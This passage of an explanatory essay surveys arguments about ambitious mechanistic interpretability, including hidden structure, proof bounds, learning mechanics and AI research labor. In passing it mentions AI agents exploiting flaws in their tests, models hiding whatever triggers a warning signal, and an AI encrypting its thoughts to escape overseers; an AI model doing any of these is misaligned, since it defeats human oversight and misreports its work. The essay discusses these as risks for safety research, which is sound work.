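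Researchers spent months on Chinchilla, and AI labor could reduce the time such work takes. The explanation's failure on a new format is more worrying, because it suggests that the explanation left something out. More labor would help with that only if the agents tested their explanations on many formats and corrected them.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* answers claims that interpretability is impossible in principle by pointing out that engineers formally verify complicated software. The seL4 kernel is an example, but its developers could simplify it to make the proof easier, and nobody has simplified a leading language model for that purpose.

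### Ruling out hidden structure

The first reader to reply to Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that no one could understand a model well enough to answer any question about it, because a model contains too much detail for one person to hold in mind. A weaker goal is for a person to be able to answer any particular question, given plenty of time. The reader objected that even this requires knowing about the whole model, because to be sure of the answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it.

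A single comparison among thousands of instructions can make a sorting program misbehave only when its first number is 7,301,886. An analyst who had explained 99.9% of the program could miss that comparison and wrongly conclude that the program always sorts. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he no longer expects researchers to understand a model so fully that the unexplained part is too small to contain deception. He doesn't think any other method can guarantee a model's honesty either.

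We can sometimes rule out an effect without explaining the part that might cause it. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points, and we can prove that the unexplained parts of the network never shift the scores by more than 1 point in total. Then those parts can't change the network's answer, whatever they do. But in a large network, such limits tend to become too loose over many layers, as they did in the work on compact proofs. AI agents could look for tighter limits, but nobody knows whether any exist with proofs short enough to be useful.

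The reader also considered settling for answers that are uncertain but more reliable than those from simpler methods. Self-repair makes even this difficult in practice, and the reader wondered how the goal would then differ from pragmatic interpretability. Another reader replied to the post that ambitious work could still be useful for longer. Training a model against a simple warning signal rewards it for hiding whatever sets off the signal, but someone who understands the cause of the problem may be able to correct it directly. The worst case raised in a further comment was that an AI system might encrypt its thoughts so that overseers could not read them.

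### Measuring progress and studying training

Gao responds to pessimism by arguing that researchers can make progress toward full understanding without defining it exactly. AI developers have made rapid progress without an agreed definition of general intelligence because they had benchmarks to improve on. Interpretability researchers could do the same with increasingly strict tests of explanations. Gao thinks this could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, and that studying it would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2.

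However, Gao thinks researchers have little incentive to meet stricter tests, because a circuit that passes one may look no more impressive than an older circuit that passed a weaker test. AI agents could help, since they don't need to build careers. But they also exploit flaws in the tests they are given, as they did when rebuilding games, so researchers would have to find and fix those flaws much faster than they do now.

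Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a different kind of understanding, a theory of how networks learn that they call learning mechanics. They expect it to predict broad quantities, such as a network's error as the network grows, but not to describe every detail. They compare a theory that described every detail to a map as large as the world. Learning mechanics would therefore not completely explain any network.

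A theory of training could partly make up for a neural network's lack of a programmer. Interpretability researchers generally assume that features are directions in a network's activations, that small groups of components carry out particular tasks, and that complex computations combine simpler ones. Simon and colleagues think a theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. Researchers could then ask which structures training tends to produce, much as biologists ask which traits natural selection would favor. But the theory wouldn't show what a particular feature means, and Simon and colleagues expect interpretability researchers to keep working that out. They point out that people can't write down a formula even for telling dogs from cats in photographs.

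They also discuss the objection that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. They think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and expect breakthroughs to come from scientists working with AI. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make this prediction less certain, because one system settled a long-standing conjecture in three days. Their other reply, which faster AI research does not weaken, is that people will need a theory they can follow in order to oversee AI systems, unless they are willing to let the systems police themselves.

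### What AI labor can and can't change

*Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP* argues for relying on automation, on the grounds that machines could very probably carry out the literal steps a person takes to understand a network, cheaply enough for even the largest models. Each network that people explain by hand should also teach them how to do the job better. This is plausible if large networks are mostly collections of parts like those people have already explained, because large networks would then differ from small ones mainly in size, which more labor can overcome.

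Agents could also reduce the difficulties caused by self-repair and unfamiliar concepts, because they can run far more experiments than people can and could write lessons like those the grandmasters received. Agents would help much less with the lack of source code or a strict test, because more agents would only propose more explanations that nobody could check.

Putting more labor into explaining a network doesn't make the network simpler. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalize. The conjecture doesn't cover answers that a network has memorized. If it is false for some important part of a network, AI agents might still describe that part correctly, but people would have to trust the description without understanding it.
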